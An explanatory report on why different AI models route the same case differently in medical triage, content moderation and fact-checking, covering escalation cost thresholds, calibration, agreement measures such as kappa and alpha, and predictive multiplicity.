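# When AI models route the same case differently, and how to resolve their disagreement

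## What is a routing decision, and how does a model make one?

A routing decision is a classification that determines who or what handles a case next. A triage nurse in an emergency department makes one for every patient who arrives. Organisations increasingly give this work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The model reads a message, claim or report and decides whether it goes to an automatic reply, a stronger model, a human reviewer, an emergency service or the police. Escalating a case means passing it to a handler with more ability, authority or time.

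Two models that receive the same case and the same instructions often pick different destinations, even when they are equally accurate on average. Sometimes one model is wrong, and sometimes the case is ambiguous, meaning that competent people with the same facts and rules would also reach different decisions. Two models can also pick the same wrong destination.

### The parts of the decision

To make a routing decision, a model reads a case together with a written rule, such as an instruction to send every message that mentions a danger to life to the on-call team. The rule sets the categories. The model produces either a verdict, which is one of the categories, or a score, which is a number for how likely the case is to belong to a category. A cut-off converts a score into a verdict, and the verdict determines the action.

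Medical triage is a clear example of routing by urgency or risk. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise how urgently a person needs care. Each of its four categories is also an action: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

Other systems route by difficulty to save money. NVIDIA's *LLM Classifier Routing* describes one in the company's Switchyard software. A classifier model rates each request as simple, medium, complex or reasoning, and the software sends it to a weak, cheap model or a strong, expensive one. The choice depends on both the rating and the software's setting. A medium request goes to the strong model under the setting for mixed traffic, but normally goes to the weak one under the setting for coding assistants. If the classifier's confidence falls below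 a minimum (0.6 in NVIDIA's sample configuration), the request goes to a default, normally the strong model.

A router can also switch models based on how the work is going. In NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing*, every conversation starts on the weak model. From the third turn, a judge model reads the opening instructions, the first user message and up to 14 recent messages, and decides whether the weak model is in lasting trouble. By default, one positive verdict is enough to move the conversation to the strong model, where it stays for the rest of the task. Someone must also choose in advance where to route a case when the router fails. If the judge crashes or times out, the conversation stays on the weak model, whereas a classifier crash in the other design normally sends the request to the strong one.

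This report covers both kinds of routing because each involves deciding whether to handle a case or pass it on. Misjudging a case's difficulty usually wastes money or produces a poor answer, while misjudging its urgency can leave a person in danger.

The score can be a confidence that the model states as a number, or the probability that it assigned to its chosen label, which the software can read off. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) combines such signals for content moderation, the removal of harmful posts. The main model answers yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A second, much simpler model then estimates the chance that this answer is right, and a low estimate sends the post to a human reviewer. If the answer is "inconclusive evidence", the post lacks context and needs a senior reviewer. "Inconclusive definition" means that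 the policy fails to cover the post and needs to be improved.

### When acting is cheaper than escalating

How sure should a model be before the system acts on its verdict? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, answer with a comparison of two costs. Suppose the verdict is right with probability p. Acting on a right verdict costs nothing and acting on a wrong one costs c_w, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating costs c_l, the labour of the person who takes over, whether or not the verdict was right. Acting is therefore cheaper when

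(1 − p) × c_w < c_l, or equivalently p > 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the escalation threshold. The model should escalate a case when its estimated chance of being right is below this threshold. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Acting on a verdict that is 90% likely to be right is then, on average, 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 times as bad as escalating, and acting on one that is 60% likely to be right is 1.6 times as bad. The threshold rises to 90% when errors are ten times as bad as escalations, and to 98% when they are fifty times as bad.

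The idea is much older than language models. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1970 rule by Chow for classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, Chow's classifier declines whenever its most probable category has a probability of 1 − c or less.

The simple rule assumes that the person who takes over always gets the case right. If that person errs with probability q, escalating costs c_l + q × c_w and the threshold drops to 1 − q − c_l/c_w. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time lowers a 75% threshold to 70%. The costs are also guesses. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose, and put a human review at about 0.64 of that cost. The simple rule would give a threshold of 36%. Instead, they searched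 held-out data for the cut-off with the lowest cost, using a formula that weights uncaught errors more heavily, and found one near 50%.

The escalation threshold is easy to confuse with a cut-off on a risk score. The threshold applies to the chance that the verdict is right; the cut-off applies to the chance that the case is urgent. A flag is a verdict that a case needs escalation. A miss is a case that needed escalation and got no flag, and a false alarm is a case that the model flagged without need. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle: choose the category with the lowest expected cost. If the chance of urgency is r, leaving the case unflagged costs r times the cost of a miss, and flagging it costs (1 − r) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper once r exceeds

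cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. A cautious system therefore has a high escalation threshold and a low risk cut-off. If an engineer entered the 75% from the earlier calculation as the risk cut-off, the system would ignore messages with a 70% chance of being urgent.

Many deployed models have neither number written down. Their thresholds are visible only in their behavior, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that these thresholds differ widely from model to model.

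### Calibration

The cost rule works only if a model's estimate of p is well calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is right on exactly 80% of the verdicts to which it assigns 80% confidence.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in a model's confidence estimates moves the escalation threshold by the same amount. A model that overstates its chances of being right by ten percentage points and escalates below 75% will act on verdicts with as little as a 65% chance of being right. If errors cost four times as much as escalations, acting on a 65% verdict costs 1.4 times as much, on average, as escalating it. An underconfident model sends people cases that it could have handled.

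Good routing needs confidence scores that are well calibrated and also separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% on every case. Its calibration error is zero, but it escalates nothing at a threshold of 75% and everything at a threshold of 85%.

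A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence, and scored them by the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random baseline.

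### Misses and false alarms in a stream of messages

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 200 are urgent. Model A flags 95% of the urgent messages and 10% of the others. Model B flags 80% of the urgent messages and 2% of the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught | 190 | 160 |
| Misses | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 980 | 196 |
| Total flags | 1,170 | 356 |
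| Share of flags that are urgent | 16% | 45% |
| Accuracy over all messages | 90.1% | 97.6% |

Model B has the higher accuracy but misses four times as many urgent messages. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 2% of messages are urgent. A program that never flagged anything would score 98%, higher than both models. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises the same objection to accuracy in safety evaluations, where harmful cases are often rare.

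Model A avoids 30 misses but produces 784 extra false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is probably that bad when the message is about chest pain, but probably not when it is about a late parcel.

### Measuring agreement between models

The obvious measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same verdict. Like accuracy, it can be misleading when most cases get the same verdict. Two programs that each flagged a random 2% of the messages would agree on about 96% of them, because both would flag so few.

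Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Shankar and Bangdiwala work through two tables with the same raw agreement of 85%. In the first, the raters use "yes" and "no" about equally often, and kappa is 0.70. In the second, "yes" dominates, chance alone would produce 78% agreement, and kappa is 0.32. In a third table the raters agree on 90% of cases but never once agree on the rare category, and kappa is −0.05.

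Models A and B behave much like the second pair. Suppose their errors are independent among the urgent messages and among the rest. Both then flag about 172 messages, A alone flags 998, B alone flags 184, and neither flags the remaining 8,646. Raw agreement is 88%, but chance agreement is 86%, so kappa is only 0.18. Both models flag just 13% of the messages that at least one of them flags.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if raters assigned the categories at random in their overall proportions. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a confusion between neighbouring levels of urgency as less serious than one between the extremes (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024, *K-Alpha Calculator*). Researchers customarily rely on ratings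 with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. For models A and B, alpha is about 0.16.

The correction makes a large difference in practice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models assess the same answers to requests for advice and decisions in regulated fields such as finance. The models' raw agreement was 99.77% on whether an answer was a refusal, but alpha was 0.40 because almost none of the answers were refusals. Their raw agreement was 73.77% on whether an answer was safe, and alpha was −0.04. One model called most of the answers unsafe, which helps explain the negative alpha.

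Similar gaps appear when people check models against human graders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders of other models' answers. On one widely used test, a raw agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human graders called ties, so the two numbers may not cover exactly the same items.

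Some researchers criticize kappa because a rare category alone can push it towards zero. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer their own measure, which stays close to raw agreement in such cases. That measure seems poorly suited to routing, where the rare category is usually the one that matters, because it gives 0.895 to the table in which the raters never agree on that category. Shankar and Bangdiwala also mention an older proposal to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately, which suits routing better.

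No measure of agreement shows which model is right. *Balanced Accuracy* gives this as a reason not to use kappa to choose a model when the correct labels are known. In the message example, model A has a kappa of 0.25 with the correct labels and model B has a kappa of 0.56, although A catches 30 more urgent messages a day. Kappa treats a miss and a false alarm as the same kind of mismatch, regardless of how much harm each does.

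## How often do different models route the same case differently?

Published rates of disagreement range from under 1% of cases to more than two thirds. The rate depends on what the models decide, how many categories they choose from and how many models take part. The studies tested models on prepared cases, not in live routing systems.

### Medical urgency

Linzmayer and colleagues found two models that were almost equally accurate but erred in opposite directions on AcuityBench, their test of medical urgency. Its 914 cases come from five public collections of chatbot conversations, forum posts, patient messages and written case descriptions. The researchers kept the existing labels for 247 cases, and 20 emergency physicians labelled the rest, with five rating each case. Accuracy scores use only the 527 cases with one clear level of urgency. Each of 12 models answered every case five times,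 and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

Accuracy ranged from 53.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 78.0%, but they made different kinds of errors. Gemini rated 18.2% of the 527 cases too urgent and 2.5% (13 cases) not urgent enough, while GPT-5-mini rated 5.5% too urgent and 16.5% (87 cases) not urgent enough. Even if GPT-5-mini also underrated all 13 cases that Gemini underrated, the two models must have given different answers on at least 74 cases, or 14%. A clinic that replaced Gemini with GPT-5-mini would see almost no change in accuracy, but would tell more than six times as many people to wait too long.

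The two models differ in the same way on 170 further cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. When giving an acceptable answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level 74.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5-mini.

These results come from a multiple-choice format. The researchers also let the models reply in ordinary prose, and a judge model, GPT-4.1, rated the urgency that each reply conveyed. In this format all 12 models underrated urgency more often. Five of them show how much the results moved:

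| Model | Right, multiple choice | Not urgent enough, multiple choice | Right, conversation | Not urgent enough, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 14.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first place to sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to first. GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in both formats but underrated urgency twice as often in conversation. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. In emergencies, the conversational replies often suggested calling a doctor first and listed the reasons to go to the emergency department further down. Some of the shift could be error by the judge,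 GPT-4.1, although it agreed with two human checkers on 75% and 84% of a sample, more often than they agreed with each other (73%). A system that infers urgency from a chatbot's prose would probably escalate fewer cases than one that asks the same model for a label.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) directly compared newer models' choices of the next step. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra could diagnose a patient on their own, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. Each model saw 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available information, for a total of 200 cases. At least two models chose different actions in 137 cases (68.5%). Gemini and GPT differed on 33.5% of cases, Qwen and Gemini on 50.5%, and Qwen and GPT on 61.5%. These figures imply that all three models chose different actions in 17 cases.

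The models still differed on 37 of the 50 patients when they had the complete record. Qwen asked for more information about half of these patients, although there was none left to give, which the models did not know. Gemini diagnosed 92% of them on its own.

The 68.5% is probably a poor guide to other systems. Much of it comes from Qwen's tendency to ask questions, and the researchers switched off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models on their default settings. The 200 cases also cover only 50 patients, each in four versions. Nobody labelled the right action for each case, so the study cannot show which model chose well.

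### Harmful content

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems for detecting hate speech: moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Every system scored the same set of more than 1.3 million sentences, built by inserting the names of 125 groups into a fixed set of hateful, neutral and positive phrases.

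The average hate score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation tool. For attacks on "woke people", OpenAI's tool averaged 0.417 and Mistral's averaged 0.943. The systems differed even more on some positive statements. Mistral's tool gave those about "alt-right members" an average of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000.

Two systems can score the same text differently and still reach the same verdict, because each has its own cut-off. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag text from a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.63. Either system would therefore flag text that it scored at 0.65 or 0.95, but only OpenAI's would flag text that it scored at 0.5.

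The study probably overstates how much current systems would differ on real posts. Its template sentences have no surrounding conversation, and the researchers deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech. Perspective API scores toxicity, which is slightly different from hate speech. The systems are also old, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes the deprecation of Perspective API as part of a wider move to general language models.

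Models agreed much more when they had real posts and a full written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, with about 3,000 words of rules. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label. On the quarter of the posts where they agreed least, they scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1. This measure of agreement stays high when one label dominates, so the figure is not comparable with the kappas and alphas of other studies.

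Models that agree on most cases can still create very different workloads for reviewers. Human annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be harmful. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 67% of the harmful posts and GPT-5.6 Terra caught 58%, but 55% of the posts Gemini flagged were harmful, compared with 31% of those GPT flagged. Gemini therefore flagged about 33 posts and GPT about 50, so a platform that chose GPT would send its reviewers about 50% more posts and catch slightly fewer harmful ones.

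The two studies differ in their models, content and measures of agreement, so the contrast between them does not prove that written rules make models agree.

Agreement also depends on the kind of harm, even when the models and instructions stay the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found near-zero agreement among the six models on the safety of financial and similar advice. For English answers to requests involving violence and other overt harms, the models reached an alpha of 0.60 on safety and 0.90 on whether an answer was a refusal, both far higher than for advice. When the researchers repeated the test in five other languages, alpha for safety stayed just below zero for advice and between 0.42 and 0.61 for overt harms.

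The models also classified the requests themselves as safe, unsafe or "dual use", meaning open to both good and bad uses. Gemma 3 27B classified 13% of the requests for advice and decisions as safe, compared with 81% for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma classified most of the others as dual use. A system that escalated every request its model did not classify as safe would escalate 87% of them with Gemma and 19% with Llama. The 300 requests are variations on 50 originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

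### Factual claims and exam questions

The largest recent comparison of leading models on real cases is on fact-checking. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) gave five models 1,000 claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, all with web search. Each rated every claim as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false, and gave its confidence on a scale of 1 to 10.

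The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims with five usable verdicts. On 23% of all claims, at least two verdicts were two or more categories apart, and on 34 claims, one model answered "true" and another "false". Gaps of two or more categories were most common on health claims (30%) and least common on history claims (13%). Alpha was 0.77, just below the customary 0.80 for reliable ratings. It is fairly high despite the many split verdicts because this version treats a gap between neighbouring categories as minor.

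The models agreed much less on how confident to be, with an alpha of 0.44. Claude gave a confidence of 9 or 10 on about half of the claims, and Gemini did so on 96%. A system that escalated every verdict with a confidence below 9 would therefore escalate about half of the claims with Claude and 4% with Gemini.

Low confidence from any one model was still a useful warning of disagreement. The verdicts were two or more categories apart on 54% of claims where at least one of the five models gave a confidence of 6 or less, and on 3% of claims where all five gave 9 or 10.

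Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, which may benefit if people distrust a single chatbot's verdict. Jordanov and colleagues had no correct answers to score against, so they measured disagreement, not accuracy. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer to 145 claims, so the researchers used the older Opus 4.8 for those. Each model ran its own web search, so two models may have judged the same claim on different evidence.

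Models disagree even on exam questions that have correct answers. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared published model answers on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and GPQA, which has 448 expert-level science questions. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs gave different answers to 16–38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of the GPQA questions. Every model received the same prompts, and the settings removed random variation.

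Those percentages are probably too high for today's best models, because 60% is a low score by late-2026 standards. Two models can give different answers only if at least one of them is wrong. If both are right on 90% of questions, they can differ on at most 20%.

### How the design of a study changes the rate

The five fact-checking models failed to agree unanimously on 63% of claims, but two of them picked at random would have differed on only about 37%, because each model added to a panel is another chance for disagreement. Individual pairs differed on between 24% and 51% of claims. The figure for pairs is relevant to a company considering replacing one model with another, while the figure for the whole panel matters if the company plans to run all five and escalate every split.

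Models can also disagree more when there are more categories to choose from. Of the 632 claims without a unanimous verdict, 400 involved only neighbouring categories, such as "true" and "mostly true". If both verdicts lead to the same action, the disagreement doesn't affect routing. But neighbouring levels in AcuityBench can lead to different actions, such as booking an appointment for the next day or calling an ambulance that night.

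Some apparent disagreement between models is variation within one model, which may answer differently when asked again. Jordanov and colleagues ran each claim only once per model, so they could not separate the two. AcuityBench reduces this problem by taking the most frequent of five answers. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), a study of models and human readers of the same documents, offers a rough comparison. GPT-5.4's agreement score was 0.272 with a second run of itself and 0.203, about three quarters as high, with Claude Opus 5.

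A disagreement rate from one task is also a weak guide to the rate on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), leading models disagreed when they graded the same medical answers against the same rubric. Each model's scores were close to physicians' scores on some tasks but not on others, and no base model matched the level of agreement among physicians on all five tasks.

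### Disagreement and error

When each case has one right answer, at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree. So if two models disagree on 30% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 30%, an average of at least 15% each.

The reverse does not hold, because models can share their errors. Two models that are each right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no cases can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them. They never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes, disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases if their errors are independent, and disagree on 40% if they never make the same mistake.

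Jordanov and colleagues use the first argument to conclude that at least one model was wrong on 63% of their claims. This conclusion holds only if each claim has exactly one right category out of the five, and they accept that some claims may fit more than one. A safer figure is the 23% of claims with verdicts two or more categories apart, because at least one verdict on each of those claims is wrong even if two neighbouring categories are both acceptable.

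Models share errors often enough that the agreement between them can overstate their accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. The models agreed well with each other (alpha 0.77) but less well with the labels that human raters had settled on (kappas of 0.52 to 0.60).

Models can also disagree because a case is ambiguous, even when no model is faulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models on texts that human coders had classified. The models disagreed with each other much more on the texts that had divided the humans. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' agreement with a human coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

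## Why do equally accurate models decide differently?

An ambiguous case makes it possible for two models to disagree, but it does not explain why each one decides as it does. Two equally accurate models may need different amounts of certainty before they act, may have learned different patterns in training, or may interpret the same rule differently. Other differences come from the wording of the prompt, chance or a model update.

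### Different thresholds for acting

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how much certainty models need before they act. They tested eight models from four families on records of real decisions and outcomes: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person.

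The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to each model's points. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses an escalation rate of 50%. A model with a high threshold escalates readily, even when its prediction is probably right.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
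| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

If a model's threshold is over 100%, the fitted line implies it would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right. On a case with a stated accuracy of 80%, GPT-5-mini would usually act and Llama 4 Maverick would usually escalate, even if both made the same prediction.

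The prompts in this part of the study didn't specify how bad an error is relative to an escalation, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. Each model in effect used a different ratio. If an error were four times as bad as an escalation, the right threshold would be 75%, so GPT-5-mini would act too often and GPT-5-nano would escalate too often.

A model's family and size did not predict its threshold. The thresholds of the two GPT models differ by 38 percentage points, and those of the two Qwen models by 25. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that moves to a larger model from the same family therefore cannot assume its reviewers will receive a similar number of cases.

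The implicit threshold is only a rough summary of a model's behaviour. Every model escalated less at high accuracy than at low accuracy, but for several models the rate rose and fell in between. Something other than the stated accuracy must have affected their choices, or the choices were partly random.

### Different estimates of their own accuracy

Two models with the same threshold will still route a case differently if one of them overestimates its chance of being right. To infer these estimates, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and recorded how often each model escalated. They then found the accuracy stated in the hint at which the same model had escalated equally often. For example, if a model escalates 40% of loan cases both without a hint and with a hint that gives an accuracy of 85%, its inferred estimate of its own accuracy is 85%.

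The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be close to correct on average but far too low in some conditions and far too high in others. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition with Wikipedia comments. It would tend to escalate loans it could have handled and act on comments it should have escalated.

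A model's confidence also did not predict its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy but still escalated readily, because its threshold was so high. Someone who only counts a model's escalations cannot tell whether its confidence or its threshold is responsible for the number.

The method assumes that a model treats an accuracy stated in the prompt the same way it treats its own estimate of the same size. The experiment cannot test this assumption, so the estimates are less certain than the escalation rates.

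### Correcting the threshold

The researchers then tried to move two models to the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, let them reason for longer before answering, or did both. The correct choice was to escalate when the stated accuracy was below 75% and to act when it was above.

| Correct choices | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
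| No intervention | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs made little difference unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but it also made the model escalate less, so its choices did not improve. The tests with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the other tests.

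Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that worked through the cost rule step by step. Under this rule, the model calculates the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiplies it by the cost ratio and escalates if the result is above 1. With an accuracy of 91% and errors ten times as bad as escalations, the result is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, so the model should act. If errors are twenty times as bad, the result is 1.8, so it should escalate. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training data.

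When the researchers removed the hint, correct choices fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks, and to between 48% and 68% when errors were four times as bad as escalations. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly with it.

Real cases rarely come with a stated accuracy, and the model was trained to do the arithmetic but not to estimate its chance of being right. An organisation could supply that number from its records, such as the model's past accuracy on similar cases. Models that apply the same costs to the same estimate should make the same choice. However, the researchers fine-tuned only one model and did not test whether the method makes different models agree.

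### Predictive multiplicity

Two models with the same threshold and perfect calibration can still make different predictions. When several equally accurate models give different answers on individual cases, this is called predictive multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on such models and traced the differences to developers' choices about data, model design, training and selection. Some of these choices are deliberate, some follow convention, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. When different choices lead to the same accuracy, developers can't use accuracy to choose between the resulting models.

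How far apart can two such models be? Like the two models with 80% accuracy in the earlier example, they disagree most often if they never make a mistake on the same case. If each has accuracy *a* on yes-or-no cases, they can differ on at most

2(1 − *a*)

of them. Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore differ on up to 20% of cases, and two with 99% accuracy on up to 2%.

Singh and Castillo (2026) prove a more general limit on disagreement, for any number of models, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a case, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about it. Average disagreement is highest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. For two models with 90% accuracy, the limit is again 20%. For a very large group, it is about 18%, because many models cannot all make their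 mistakes on separate cases.

Real models usually stay below these limits. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to classify medical images. Their main experiment paired each of five kinds of image with each of four model designs. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer.

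Despite this tiny difference, the copies disagreed about some patients. With one model design, at least one of the 50 copies gave a different answer on 1.2% of the blood cell images. With another design, this happened on 50% of the breast ultrasound images. The ultrasound task had only 546 training images and 156 test images, and the copies were correct about 88% of the time.

The 50% figure exaggerates how often a decision would change if a clinic replaced one copy with another, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 copies differs from the rest. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that better reflects the effect on one patient. If a group of independently trained models is well calibrated as a whole, two of its members differ about as often as each is wrong. Two ultrasound models with error rates of 12% would then differ on about 12% of images, half the theoretical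 maximum.

Some of the copies were probably not equally accurate. The researchers' main statistical test could not distinguish 998 of the 1,000 copies from the best one in their group, but that test is lenient. A second test, which compares two models case by case, found that many copies differed from the best one.

More accurate models gave more stable answers. On retinal scans, a larger version of one design raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and raised the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed by 9.9 percentage points. Stability barely changed where the larger version was no more accurate.

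Lockfisch and colleagues also tested abstention. Groups of two, five or ten copies answered only when all members agreed, and left the remaining cases for a human expert. The groups answered fewer cases than single models, but their answers were more accurate. In most tests, two such groups contradicted each other less often than two single models did, although some breast ultrasound groups were less stable. Abstention could not catch mistakes that every copy made, which were common on chest X-rays.

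In a study of recidivism in Catalonia, Singh and Castillo found less disagreement between models than their own formula allows. They used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to predict whether a person would return to prison within five years. They searched for simple scoring models that were almost as accurate as the best one they had found and had similar error rates across age, sex and nationality groups. They found 78, which gave quite different weights to the same facts about a prisoner.

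Two models picked at random nevertheless agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. If the models were right about 65% of the time, like the formulas that started the search, they would agree on about 54% of people in the worst case.

Models that agreed could still both be wrong. Two models that were each 65% accurate and disagreed about 9% of people would both be wrong about roughly 30%. The researchers also suggest that their extra requirements, such as similar error rates across groups, may have ruled out models that would have disagreed more.

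Singh and Castillo settled the remaining disagreements by giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Compared with the formulas that started the search, this reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of the people who did not return to prison, but raised misses from 17% to 31% of those who did. They argue that doubt should favour the prisoner, who suffers the consequences of a false alarm. In an emergency service, the same principle would usually favour the highest score, because the patient suffers the consequences of a miss.

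Both studies involved small, specialised models. Language models from different companies differ in much more than a random starting value, so they have more ways to reach the same accuracy with different answers. But they may also share training data and therefore make the same mistakes, so neither study's disagreement rate would apply to them.

### Different readings of one written rule

Language models can also disagree because they follow written instructions, which these image classifiers and scoring formulas do not. Majumdar and colleagues studied this source of disagreement using the 177-rule moderation policy they had compiled for the social network Bluesky. They gave each model 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated and asked it to label each post, briefly justify the label and quote the parts of the policy that supported it.

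Across the whole test, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each cited only about half of the rules. When they chose the same label, they also tended to cite the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the rules, ranked by how often they were cited, came in the same order for both models. When the two models chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

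Some disagreements followed a pattern. Gemma often labelled a post as rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labelled the same post as safe and cited an exception to the rule. For adult content, Qwen chose "porn" for many posts that Gemma called "sexual" or "figurative". The disagreement over rudeness probably matters more for routing, because only one of the two verdicts would lead to any action. Posts with different adult content labels may still go to the same reviewer.

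It was often unclear which reading was better. Two of the researchers independently judged the disputed decisions, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). They preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of the cases that Gemma called "sexual" and Qwen called "porn", but on the disputes between "rude" and "safe", they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. A clearer rule might settle some of these disputes.

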